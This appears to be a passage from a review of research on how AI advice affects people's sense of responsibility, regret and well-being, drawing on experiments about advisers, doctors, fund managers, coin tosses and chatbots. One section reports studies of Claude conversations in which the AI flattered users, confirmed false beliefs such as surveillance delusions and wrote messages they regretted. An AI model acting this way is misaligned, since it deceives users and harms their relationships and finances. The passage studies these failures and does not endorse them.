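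Experiments with real choices have found smaller differences between AI and human partners, or none. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people divided money, sharing the decision with either a person or a machine. Perceived responsibility and guilt didn't differ significantly between the two. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, cite their earlier study of advice about ethical decisions, in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser as much as with a human one.

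The 2025 experiment is about blame from others. Leib and colleagues first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 and giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option, and the others read none. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the decision-maker for each combination of advice and choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points each time, and each point cost the decision-maker three.

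| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment | Responsibility placed on the adviser (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | – |
| AI recommended the selfish option | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Person recommended the selfish option | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| AI recommended the generous option | 6.03 | about 16 to 17 |
| Person recommended the generous option | 6.21 | 15.9 |

Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Leib and colleagues had expected human advice to reduce it more. In a result they describe as exploratory, participants assigned about two points more responsibility to the human adviser than to the AI, but people who followed human advice weren't punished less.

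Two points is much less than the 7 to 10 in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that the advisers in Leib and colleagues' experiment only made recommendations, and everyone knew who had made the selfish choice. With the loans, nobody knew which member had made the mistake, so judgments depended more on beliefs about what an AI can be responsible for. Differences in how people judge themselves and others don't fully explain the gap, because participants in the fourth of Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments assigned a third person, Jo, about 9 points more responsibility when Jo's teammate was an AI. Chatbot advice is closer to Leib and colleagues' experiment in that the user knows who made the final decision.

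Participants in Leib and colleagues' study also assigned most of the responsibility to the decision-maker, even when the advice was selfish. On these figures, the engineer's brother would be somewhat more lenient if she said "The chatbot told me to", but he would still hold her about 64% responsible.

### The feeling of being in control

People can judge that they caused something without having felt in control of it. Psychologists call this feeling of control the sense of agency. They often measure it by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect, which seems shorter when the person acted voluntarily.

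Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used this method in two experiments in which people instructed a computer to act for them. Participants felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome. But when the researchers asked them afterwards, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

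An earlier study by Roland Pfister and colleagues found much the same feelings when people gave instructions to another person. People may therefore lose some sense of agency whenever someone or something else acts for them. Didion and colleagues also cite an experiment in which heavy computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. They cite a study of automated air traffic control with similar results.

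The way an AI helps also seems to affect how much control people feel. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), participants replied to emails without AI, by prompting an AI, or by answering AI-generated questions. They felt less agency and control when answering questions than with either of the other methods. Judging by the reported statistics, the study had only about a dozen participants, but the effect was large and the comparison with no AI is useful.

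By contrast, some users interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) felt that AI had increased their agency. Others, who already felt in charge of their lives, reported no change. The engineer might feel more in control because she can ask a chatbot about visas and pensions at midnight, even if she feels less responsible for moving to Toronto.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* argues that evidence is growing that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. One study it describes shows how hard this is to measure. People said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

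Didion and colleagues suggest designing systems that encourage users to reflect on their responsibility. If reflection makes people feel more responsible, a researcher's questions could do the same. The engineer might live in Toronto for a year without feeling responsible for the move, then say she was responsible when a researcher asks. Her answer would be sincere, but it could understate how much relying on the chatbot had spared her from self-blame that year.

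### Comparing AI with a person or with nobody

Most of these experiments compare AI with a human helper. Only a few include people who had no help.

| Study | Measure | What the researchers compared AI help with |
|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Reward or punishment by others | Own work, in a separate comparison from delegating to a person |
| Kornowicz and colleagues | Regret | A human analyst |
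| Stachowicz and Idzikowska | Regret and disappointment | A human expert |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Share of responsibility | A human teammate |
| Leib and colleagues | Punishment by others | A human adviser and no advice |

Comparing an AI with a human helper can show that the AI reduces how responsible people feel by less than the human does, but it can't show whether the AI reduces it at all. Suppose people feel 56 points of responsibility for a mistake made with an AI teammate and 45 for one made with a human teammate. If they would have felt 90 points for a mistake made alone, the AI reduced their responsibility by 34 points, but if they would have felt 56, it made no difference. Nyilasy and colleagues' experiments would give the same result in both cases because they measured only the difference between 56 and 45.

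The regret results have the same limitation. When AI was the norm, participants rated regret at about 3.9 out of 5 for the employee who used it and about 3.3 for the one who asked the analyst. There was no third employee who wrote the report alone and got the same complaint, so the ratings don't show whether using AI reduced regret or increased it. An increase would match Woolley and Sah's finding that participants felt worse after they followed a bad suggestion against their own judgement.

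The two experiments that included people who decided without help both found that AI reduced punishment, but they measured how others react, not regret. To test whether AI shifts regret, researchers would need to compare the regret of people who decide alone, with an AI, or with a human adviser after the same bad outcome.

Whether it matters more how AI advice compares with human advice or with no advice depends on what people would do without a chatbot. For a consulting firm that replaces its senior analysts with AI, the comparison with human advice matters more, and the evidence so far suggests that its staff may regret failures more after the change. But many people who ask a chatbot about a job offer late at night would otherwise have asked nobody. The finding that AI advice relieves people of less responsibility than human advice does means it could still relieve them of quite a lot.

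### When the AI can't be at fault

Even if people are willing to blame an AI, it can't be a defendant or compensate a victim under current American law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people assign blame in such cases by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four unintentional harms, which included a leaked manuscript, lost business data and a weight-loss plan that injured someone with kidney problems.

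The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and had them divide the blame again. About 36% of the jurors had originally put some blame on the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript at first, then went different ways:

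| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's blame to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to the blame they already had. The third moved the AI's 15%, plus some of the company's share, to the victim and the user. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the third juror's new answer would cut the victim's award for a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

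Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. If the company should take all of the AI's blame, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, or 73%. If dividing that blame in proportion is also acceptable, the figure falls to 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI makes people see the victim or user as more at fault, because the higher one includes jurors who only rescaled their earlier answers. Even the 27% may include jurors who would have changed their minds anyway, since the study had no group that divided the blame a second time with the AI still on the list.

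By the stricter standard, the user took on extra blame in 48 of the 97 judgements and the victim in 40, including some in which both did. The user and the victim were different people in the study's scenarios, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice about their own life is usually both. Outside a courtroom, nobody has to rule out blaming the AI, so the engineer's brother can keep blaming the chatbot. If he decides that it makes no sense to be angry with a program, he can blame the company that made it or his sister, who was the one who left their father in Lisbon.

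## Regret among patients, investors and people who let a coin decide

Nguyen and colleagues' jurors judged invented cases, and most experiments on regret ask people to imagine an outcome or give them only a few pounds to lose. Patients and investors live with real outcomes for years, and many leave the decision to a doctor or a fund manager. Researchers can rarely choose at random who delegates, so differences in regret may come from the kind of person who hands over a decision, or from the kind of decision.

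### Patients who leave the decision to a doctor

Patients usually report little regret. A systematic review of 59 studies that used the Decision Regret Scale for real health decisions found an average score of 16.5 out of 100.

Some groups of patients report much more regret. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, men who had radiotherapy for prostate cancer averaged 11, and 12% scored above 25. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, the average was 23.6, and 39% scored above 25. In *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, Canadians rated their regret about their most difficult decision and averaged 28.8. Those who had struggled with whether to stop a treatment averaged 41.2.

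These differences probably depend more on the illness and the treatment than on who decided. If seriously ill patients are more likely to let a doctor decide, a simple comparison will make doctors' decisions look more regrettable than they are.

The reviews don't establish whether patients regret a doctor's decision less than their own. The review of 59 studies most often linked regret to feeling torn or uncertain while deciding, dissatisfaction with the decision, poor physical health afterwards, and anxiety. Szproch and Maguire, who reviewed 72 studies of cancer patients, linked it to similar factors, including an unsatisfactory decision process and a lack of social support. Neither list includes who made the decision, although some patients may have found the process unsatisfactory because a doctor shut them out of it. Chichua, Brivio and colleagues (2022) note in *Shared decision-making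 and the lessons learned about decision regret in cancer patients* that patients still report regret despite great efforts to include them in decisions.

Whether patients got the role they wanted may affect regret more than who decided. In the chronic pain survey, people reported less regret when they had the role they wanted in the decision. This can make doctors' decisions look better or worse than they are. In an invented example, patients' regret scores average 10 when they get the role they wanted and 30 when they don't, whoever decides. Patients whose doctor decided average 14 if 80% of them wanted that, and patients who decided for themselves average 20 if only half of them wanted to. Leaving the decision to a doctor then seems to reduce regret by 6 points, although who decides has no effect in itself.

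People in the same survey reported less regret if they had known nothing about the options beforehand. They may have had no clear idea of what they were giving up, so their low regret doesn't necessarily mean they chose well.

Patients who answer questions about regret may also differ from those who don't. In *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors*, 3,408 men returned a questionnaire, but 113 skipped the questions about regret. Those 113 had more often played a passive part in the decision about surgery and had a lower quality of life. The regret results therefore leave out some of the men most likely to have left the decision to a doctor and then done badly. So few missing answers wouldn't change the average much, but a company that surveys chatbot users could easily get no answer from most of them.

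Regret can also depend on when people are asked. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* cites a large study of men with prostate cancer in which regret became more common over time after radiotherapy but less common under active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the tumour instead of treating it straight away. The engineer's answer after one year in Toronto might likewise differ from her answer after five.

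### Parents whose babies' life support ended

Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (*Tragic Choices*, 2009) avoided some of these problems by studying one type of decision with one outcome. They analysed 19 interviews with parents whose babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, while in the ten French cases the doctors had made it and taken the parents' consent for granted.

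The American parents often spoke of guilt. One mother felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most seemed to be coping better. One said she had no regrets about the decision because she hadn't made it. But some French parents resented having no say. Some Americans who had wanted to be involved wished they hadn't had to make this particular choice.

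The two groups differed in other ways. French doctors gave parents less information about the alternatives, and American parents dealt with medical teams that kept changing. French parents may also have trusted doctors more to begin with. The interviews took place within months of the death, so they can't show whether the difference lasted.

The American parents' choice was also narrower than it seemed, because doctors often offered to withdraw treatment from babies who were likely to die anyway. Some parents therefore felt guilty about a death they probably could not have prevented. People can feel more or less responsible for an outcome than their real influence over it warrants.

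Botti and colleagues ran three vignette experiments with students at Cornell University to isolate the effect of choosing. The students imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby on a ventilator. She would die if treatment stopped, and if it continued she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving with severe brain damage. Some students made the decision, and others read that the doctors had made it. All the students then rated how well words such as "upset", "distressed" and "guilty" described their mood, from 1 to 9.

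The table gives the average for these negative feelings in the first and third experiments, counting only students whose imagined baby died because treatment stopped.

| What the doctors told the parents | Parents decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| First experiment: only the doctors' decision | – | 7.53 |
| Third experiment: both options | 7.42 | 6.40 |
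| Third experiment: both options, and that only withdrawal made sense | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Students felt better when the doctors decided, but only if the doctors had explained both options. In the chronic pain survey, by contrast, people who had known nothing about the options reported less regret. One possible reason is that students reading about Julie could see that the doctors were leaving the parents out, while a patient may never learn that another treatment existed.

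The second experiment is harder to interpret. The doctors always continued treatment, and students again felt better when the doctors decided (6.25, against 6.97 when students chose). However, 77 of the 111 students who chose for themselves withdrew treatment, so most of them were imagining a death, while the other group was not. Botti and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on which option students preferred, but one group in that comparison had only 15 people.

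None of the experiments measured regret, and the usual measure, the Decision Regret Scale, might have given a misleading result. In the first experiment, students who chose for themselves felt worse than informed students whose doctors decided, but they were more confident that the decision was the best one (6.77 out of 9, against 5.59). The scale mostly reflects whether people think the choice was right, so the students whose doctors decided could have scored higher on regret despite feeling better.

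The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI advice. These parents kept the final say, but the doctors told them there was nothing else to be done. Botti and colleagues conclude that this strong recommendation made the parents feel less like the cause of Julie's death. If so, advice can bring as much relief as delegation when it leaves no reasonable alternative. A chatbot that tells the engineer "Toronto is the only sensible option" might make her feel less responsible than one that lists pros and cons, even if the evidence for Toronto is the same.

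But the data only modestly support this conclusion. With the recommendation, negative feelings were 0.61 points lower among students who decided and 0.49 points higher among those whose doctors decided. Nearly half of the narrowing therefore came from the second group feeling worse, which the explanation doesn't predict. A calculation from the reported averages suggests that a fall of 0.61 points would occur by chance about one time in nine.

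### Investors who can blame a fund manager

Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value more readily than shares that have lost it, a pattern called the disposition effect. With funds run by a manager, they tend to do the reverse. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2016), in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, explain both patterns by people's reluctance to admit mistakes. To sell a losing share, an investor has to accept that buying it was a bad idea. An investor with a losing fund can blame the manager instead, and sell the fund as a way to dismiss them.

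They tested this with records from 128,829 accounts at an American brokerage between 1991 and 1996. They looked only at months in which an investor sold something, to be sure the investor was paying attention. The table, based on Chang and colleagues' 2013 working paper, gives the chance that the investor sold a particular holding in such a month.

| Holding | If it had lost value | If it had gained value |
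|---|---|---|
| Shares, all investors | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Share funds, all investors | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Shares, investors who held both at the time | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| Share funds, investors who held both at the time | 23.2% | 18.4% |

In the last two rows, the same investors kept their losing shares and sold their losing funds. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that shares and funds attract different kinds of people.

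Index funds provide another test, because their managers track a market index rather than pick investments. If investors sell losing funds because they blame the manager, they should have less reason to sell a losing index fund. The investors were about as likely to sell index funds that had gained as ones that had lost. The data included few index funds, so the difference from other funds was only borderline significant in the basic comparison.

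A loss may be evidence that the manager is bad at picking shares, so investors could sensibly take their money away for reasons other than blame or regret. Chang and colleagues call this explanation learning, and they ran an experiment partly to test it.

For 12 weeks, 520 finance students at the University of Southern California traded with an imaginary $100,000 at real market prices. The game counted towards their course grade. Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to trade either 30 well-known shares or 30 managed funds, and had them write a reason for every purchase. Some students saw their reasons again when they went to sell. Some of the fund traders used a version of the website that replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire" and linked to the fund managers' biographies.

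The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely students were to sell a holding that had gained value than one that had lost value. A negative number means they were more likely to sell holdings that had lost value.

| What changed | Students who didn't get the change | Students who did |
|---|---|---|
| Share traders saw their reasons again | −3.5 | +12.2 |
| Fund traders saw their reasons again | −4.8 | −25.9 |
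| Fund traders saw "hire" and "fire" | −5.9 | −27.0 |

The reminder is the stronger evidence for the role of blame. It only repeated what students had already written, but it made share traders keep their losing shares and fund traders sell their losing funds. Chang and colleagues argue that the reminder made the mistake harder to ignore, so students tried harder to escape it in whatever way they could. In a survey afterwards, students who had received either change didn't report learning more about the managers' skill than the other students did.

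However, the two groups may have written different kinds of reasons. If a student bought a fund for its excellent record, a loss undermines that reason, and the reminder makes this plain. But a student who bought a share because the company was sound and the price low may see it as an even better purchase after the price falls further. The reminder could then have opposite effects without anybody blaming a manager. The "fire" wording is even weaker evidence, because the word suggests what to do with someone who performs badly, and the biographies gave students new information.

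*Cut your losses and let your profits run* reports experiments in which the disposition effect reversed when people attributed their gains to outside factors and their losses to their own faults. This further complicates the theory, since on Chang and colleagues' account, people who blame themselves should be especially reluctant to sell at a loss. Perhaps people who have already accepted the blame no longer need to avoid it by holding on to a losing investment.

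Even so, sales records have an advantage over regret ratings because nobody asked the brokerage's customers how they felt, so no question could prompt regret or lead them to understate it. The records also show what people do about a bad outcome. The investors Chang and colleagues studied were quicker to reverse a bad decision when they had a manager to blame, even though blame might be expected to slow people down if it turns regret into disappointment.

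The engineer's case may be different. An investor who sells a fund undoes the decision and gets rid of the manager at the same time, but if the engineer blames the chatbot, she can stop using it and still stay in Toronto.

Sales records also can't show whether the manager made investors better off. Chang and colleagues note that shares that have lost value tend to keep doing badly, so holding on to them costs investors money. Fund returns don't persist in the same way, so selling a losing fund is unlikely to improve an investor's returns.

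Most AI advice falls somewhere between picking one's own shares and paying a fund manager. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Zur Shapira and Itzhak Venezia, which found a weaker disposition effect among investors who traded with a broker's help than among those who traded alone. This fits the idea that an adviser takes some of the blame, but the brokers may just have told their clients to sell losing shares.

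### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) used coin tosses to randomise the push towards a major decision. The economist set up a website for people who were undecided about a change, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or getting a tattoo. They tossed a virtual coin, with one side meaning that they should make the change and the other that they should leave things as they were. They answered questions about their happiness and their decision after two months, and about their happiness again after six. The analysis covers 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 762 about moving.

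After two months, about 63% of people's actions matched the coin toss, compared with the 50% Levitt would expect if everyone had ignored it. For important decisions, the figure was 56%. Getting heads, which stood for change, raised the chance that someone made an important change by about 11 percentage points.

People who made a change were happier than those who didn't, but they may have differed in many other ways. The coin solves this problem, because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt's calculation is essentially:

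effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Suppose that people who got heads end up an average of 0.24 points happier on a 10-point scale than people who got tails, and that heads led 11.2% of people to make a change they otherwise wouldn't have made. If the coin affected happiness only by causing those changes, the people who made them gained an average of 0.24 ÷ 0.112, or about 2.1 points. Levitt's estimate for important decisions after six months was similar, at 2.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.4.

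Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error. Two months after the toss, the coin had changed so few people's decisions about moving that the same calculation gave an impossible gain of 56 points on the 10-point scale. The estimate for quitting a job, 5.2 points after six months, is statistically significant but too large to take literally.

Levitt also asked people whether they had made the correct decision and whether they would make it again with perfect foresight. These questions resemble items on the Decision Regret Scale. For both, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and 0.5 means neither. The table gives the estimated effect of making a change.

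| Answer | Important decisions | Less important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision, after two months | +0.46 | +0.29 |
| Same decision with perfect foresight, after two months | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Happiness out of 10, after two months | +0.55 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Happiness out of 10, after six months | +2.15 | −0.08 (not significant) |

The right-hand column shows why people's approval of a decision is a poor measure of its benefit. Across all the less important decisions, people who made a change because of the coin became much more likely to say they had decided correctly, but they were no happier on average. The confidence interval after two months rules out an average gain of more than about 0.2 points. People who went on a diet were happier after two months but showed no clear gain after six. Happiness isn't the only benefit, since giving up drinking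 can improve someone's health without making them happier. But in general, answers about the decision were only weakly related to answers about happiness, with correlations of 0.18 for the question about the correct decision and 0.10 for the one about perfect foresight.

Levitt's results for important decisions also seem to conflict with the finding by Han and colleagues that people tend to feel less regret after keeping the status quo, because his participants were more satisfied after changing something. But they had been seriously considering a change, and their answers covered both good and bad outcomes, whereas many experiments on regret look only at bad ones. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major decisions. If that is right, a chatbot could make such people happier by encouraging them to change, even if it knew nothing about them.

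The participants were unusual in being willing to let a coin influence their lives. They also tended to be young, male and well educated, and most had heard of the website through Freakonomics, Levitt's popular books and podcast. The estimate applies only to people whose decisions the coin changed, so it can't show that quitting would make the average employee happier.

Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six, partly because the project ended before some people were due for the second one. An earlier version of the study, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), used reports from participants' friends to check who had dropped out. People who had followed the coin, according to their friends, were more likely to answer the two-month survey than those who hadn't (86%, against 80%). Levitt estimates that this could account for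 a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on decisions. He found no sign that people who were happy after heads were especially likely to reply, which would have been a more serious problem for the happiness results.

Errors in self-reports are harder to rule out. Someone who left a partner because of a coin toss may claim to be happier to avoid the regret of having been wrong. Friends also rated people who made a change as happier, but too few friends replied to test whether the change was the cause. The estimate of 2.15 points therefore depends on participants' own reports.

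Levitt suggests that some people may follow a coin to avoid regret. His experiment can't test this, because everyone in it tossed a coin. A coin may also be a poor way to avoid regret, since whoever flips it seems to remain fully responsible. But if the coin did make people feel less responsible for a drastic change, some of their extra happiness could be relief, which doesn't count as a benefit here.

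Researchers could use the same design with a chatbot by randomly varying which option it favours when neither looks clearly better. If the chatbot's recommendation changed four times as many decisions as the coin did, a trial could estimate the effect on happiness equally precisely with a sixteenth of the participants, or about 180 people instead of the 2,874 in Levitt's six-month analysis of important decisions.

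## What users of AI advice report and whether they were better off

Levitt asked the same people about their decisions and their happiness. Most studies of AI users have either measured how people fared after a chatbot advised them without asking about regret, or recorded approval or regret without finding out how the decision turned out.

### A trial that measured well-being

The most direct evidence on whether users benefit comes from a randomised trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Everyone first chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned most participants to get advice on it and the rest, the control group, to chat about hobbies. About 95% of participants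 returned two to three weeks later to report how they were and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

Of those who got personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. The figure was 62% even for the most serious problems. But at follow-up, their well-being was almost the same as the control group's, with a difference of −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a score that combined ten questionnaires. Right after the conversation, the advice group had scored 0.09 lower than the control group, probably because talking about a problem is less cheerful than talking about a hobby.

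The advice may still have had some value. The hobby chatbot also made suggestions, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed them. Every group had a conversation, so the trial would have missed any benefit that both kinds of chat provided. But well-being returned roughly to its starting level after both kinds of chat, which makes a large shared benefit unlikely.

Two to three weeks is also too short to judge many decisions. The engineer, for example, would have only just handed in her notice. GPT-4o is an old model, so current ones may give better advice.

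An average could also hide that the advice helped some people and harmed others. Luettgau and colleagues checked for serious harm by counting people whose answers moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, and found about 6–8% in every group. This is somewhat reassuring about mental health, but the questionnaires wouldn't detect that someone had taken a slightly worse job.

People who followed the advice seemed to benefit from it. The table compares them with people who had the same kind of conversation but didn't follow the advice.

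| How followers differed from non-followers | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of whether the advice made them feel better (5-point scale) | +1.00 | +0.98 |
| Change in well-being by follow-up | +0.11 | +0.17 |

The control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, shows the same pattern as the advised group in the middle column. A company that surveyed only the people it had advised would miss this and could easily conclude that its advice worked. Following almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those already motivated to change their lives may have been more likely to follow advice and would have felt better anyway. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

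Personalising the chatbot's advice made a small difference. When the chatbot had participants' earlier answers, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't, and well-being at follow-up was 0.05 points higher. But people who got personalised advice did no better than the control group.

Luettgau and colleagues reported no measure of regret, though their design suits the question well. Participants chose an area of life before they were randomly assigned to a group, so the researchers could have asked both groups about a recent decision in that area. If the advised group had regretted its decisions less but been no better off, that would have been the strongest evidence so far for the responsibility reading.

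### Liking an adviser

Users may think highly of advice that doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without getting any advice. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree). Donations didn't differ between the three groups.

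This result is useful because the study included a group without advice. If Maier and colleagues had surveyed only the people who talked to the AI, they would have found that users were satisfied, but not that the conversation had made so little difference.

Advice can also change people in ways that are hard to call good or bad. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which participants reflected on their career goals over four days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. This could lead someone with an unsuitable plan to a better career, but it could also cause someone with a good plan months of needless doubt.

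*Tailored to you* asked 992 participants about regret in a study where they discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered their earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long survey, and the third's had no personal information. Neither of the first two groups differed significantly from the third in regret about sharing information or about their decisions during the study.

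This provides little evidence about whether AI advice reduces regret, because all three groups used a chatbot. The measure also mixes regret about telling a machine something private with regret about a decision. Five days is hardly long enough to learn whether it was wise to confront a sister or forgive a friend. The results include no measure of well-being either, so even a clear difference in regret would have been hard to interpret.

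With each session over the five days, participants in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. They had little chance to see whether earlier advice had worked, so familiarity probably explains part of the rise. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

They also agreed more strongly than before that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. Norm theory suggests that such a change would reduce self-blame after bad advice. The study had no comparison group that answered the same questions without using a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the change came from using one.

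### Approval of conversations that could mislead

Companies' own records provide much larger samples. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for three ways a conversation could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values.

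| What the conversation could distort | How | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms false beliefs or makes things up | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgements | The user leaves moral questions to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user leaves personal decisions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

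One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test on conversations that people had also rated, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly loose standard with only four levels, since a "moderate" counts as close enough when a person chose "severe", so the rates below are rough.

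Only about 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The other two types of severe case were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of the first type. Moderate or severe cases of any type were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%), so people are most at risk in the kinds of personal decision where regret matters most.

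Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For every type of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

That doesn't yet show that users approve of harm, because a conversation can have the potential for distortion without harming the user. Someone who asks an AI to decide and gets a sensible answer may have good reason to be pleased. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Better evidence comes from the few conversations in which a user showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

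Sharma and colleagues found such signs for beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), for actions in about 270 (0.018%), and for value judgements in none. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in things like secret surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation, but most of these users kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. In the rated sample, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs got more approval than average.

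This is the clearest evidence that people can approve of AI advice and not regret following it even when they end up worse off. This can happen without their shifting responsibility to the AI. Suppose a chatbot convinces a woman that her partner is spying on her, and she leaves him. If he wasn't spying, she may have lost a good relationship, but she believes that staying would have been worse. Her regret in the illustrative formula is therefore zero, even if she feels entirely responsible for leaving.

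In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent messages that the AI wrote or coached them on, mostly to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately. The AI-written summary of these conversations illustrates what users wrote with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but these aren't exact quotations.

These users didn't escape regret by blaming the AI. The same summary includes "you made me do stupid things" but also mentions crying and self-blame. The remark about intuition fits Woolley and Sah's finding that people blame themselves more after following bad advice against their own judgement. Timing may also have mattered, since someone who sends a message that doesn't sound like them can get an angry reply within minutes, while someone with a false belief about a partner may never get such clear evidence that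 they were wrong.

The researchers identified distorted actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so they would tend to miss anyone who sent an AI-written message that misrepresented them and never minded. Their findings therefore don't show that people usually regret such messages. Conversations with distorted actions also got much lower approval ratings than average, but this would be expected if regret was often the reason for including them.

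Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation on its own. If the engineer asked Claude about Toronto in March, moved in June and was miserable by December, the March conversation would contain no sign of it. She might never tell a chatbot that she regretted the move, or she might mention it in a new conversation that the researchers couldn't connect to the first. They note that their figures for actual distortion are probably too low for this reason. The figures could also be too high, since a model that reads only one person's account can't check whether the partner really was spying.

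User approval also affects how AI models behave, because companies train them on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies roughly as human raters would, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite distorting replies. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not much change how common distortion was. So training on preferences may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to solve it.

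Chatbots most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought. According to Stanford (2026), researchers who study flattering advice could make a model more critical by telling it to begin its reply with "wait a minute". Users might like a more critical chatbot less. If the engineer heard three good objections to Toronto and went anyway, she might also find it harder to excuse herself later. Approval could then fall and regret could rise even if people made better decisions.

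### Errors that users don't notice

The Claude records can't show whether AI made users more confident than they would have been without it. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

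In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles. A randomly chosen two-thirds could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about 80% of the time.

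| | Correct answers | Confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No access to AI | 45.8% | 65.3 |
| Access to AI, puzzles where it was right | 71.0% | – |
| Access to AI, puzzles where it was wrong | 31.5% | – |
| Access to AI, all puzzles | about 51% | 77.0 |

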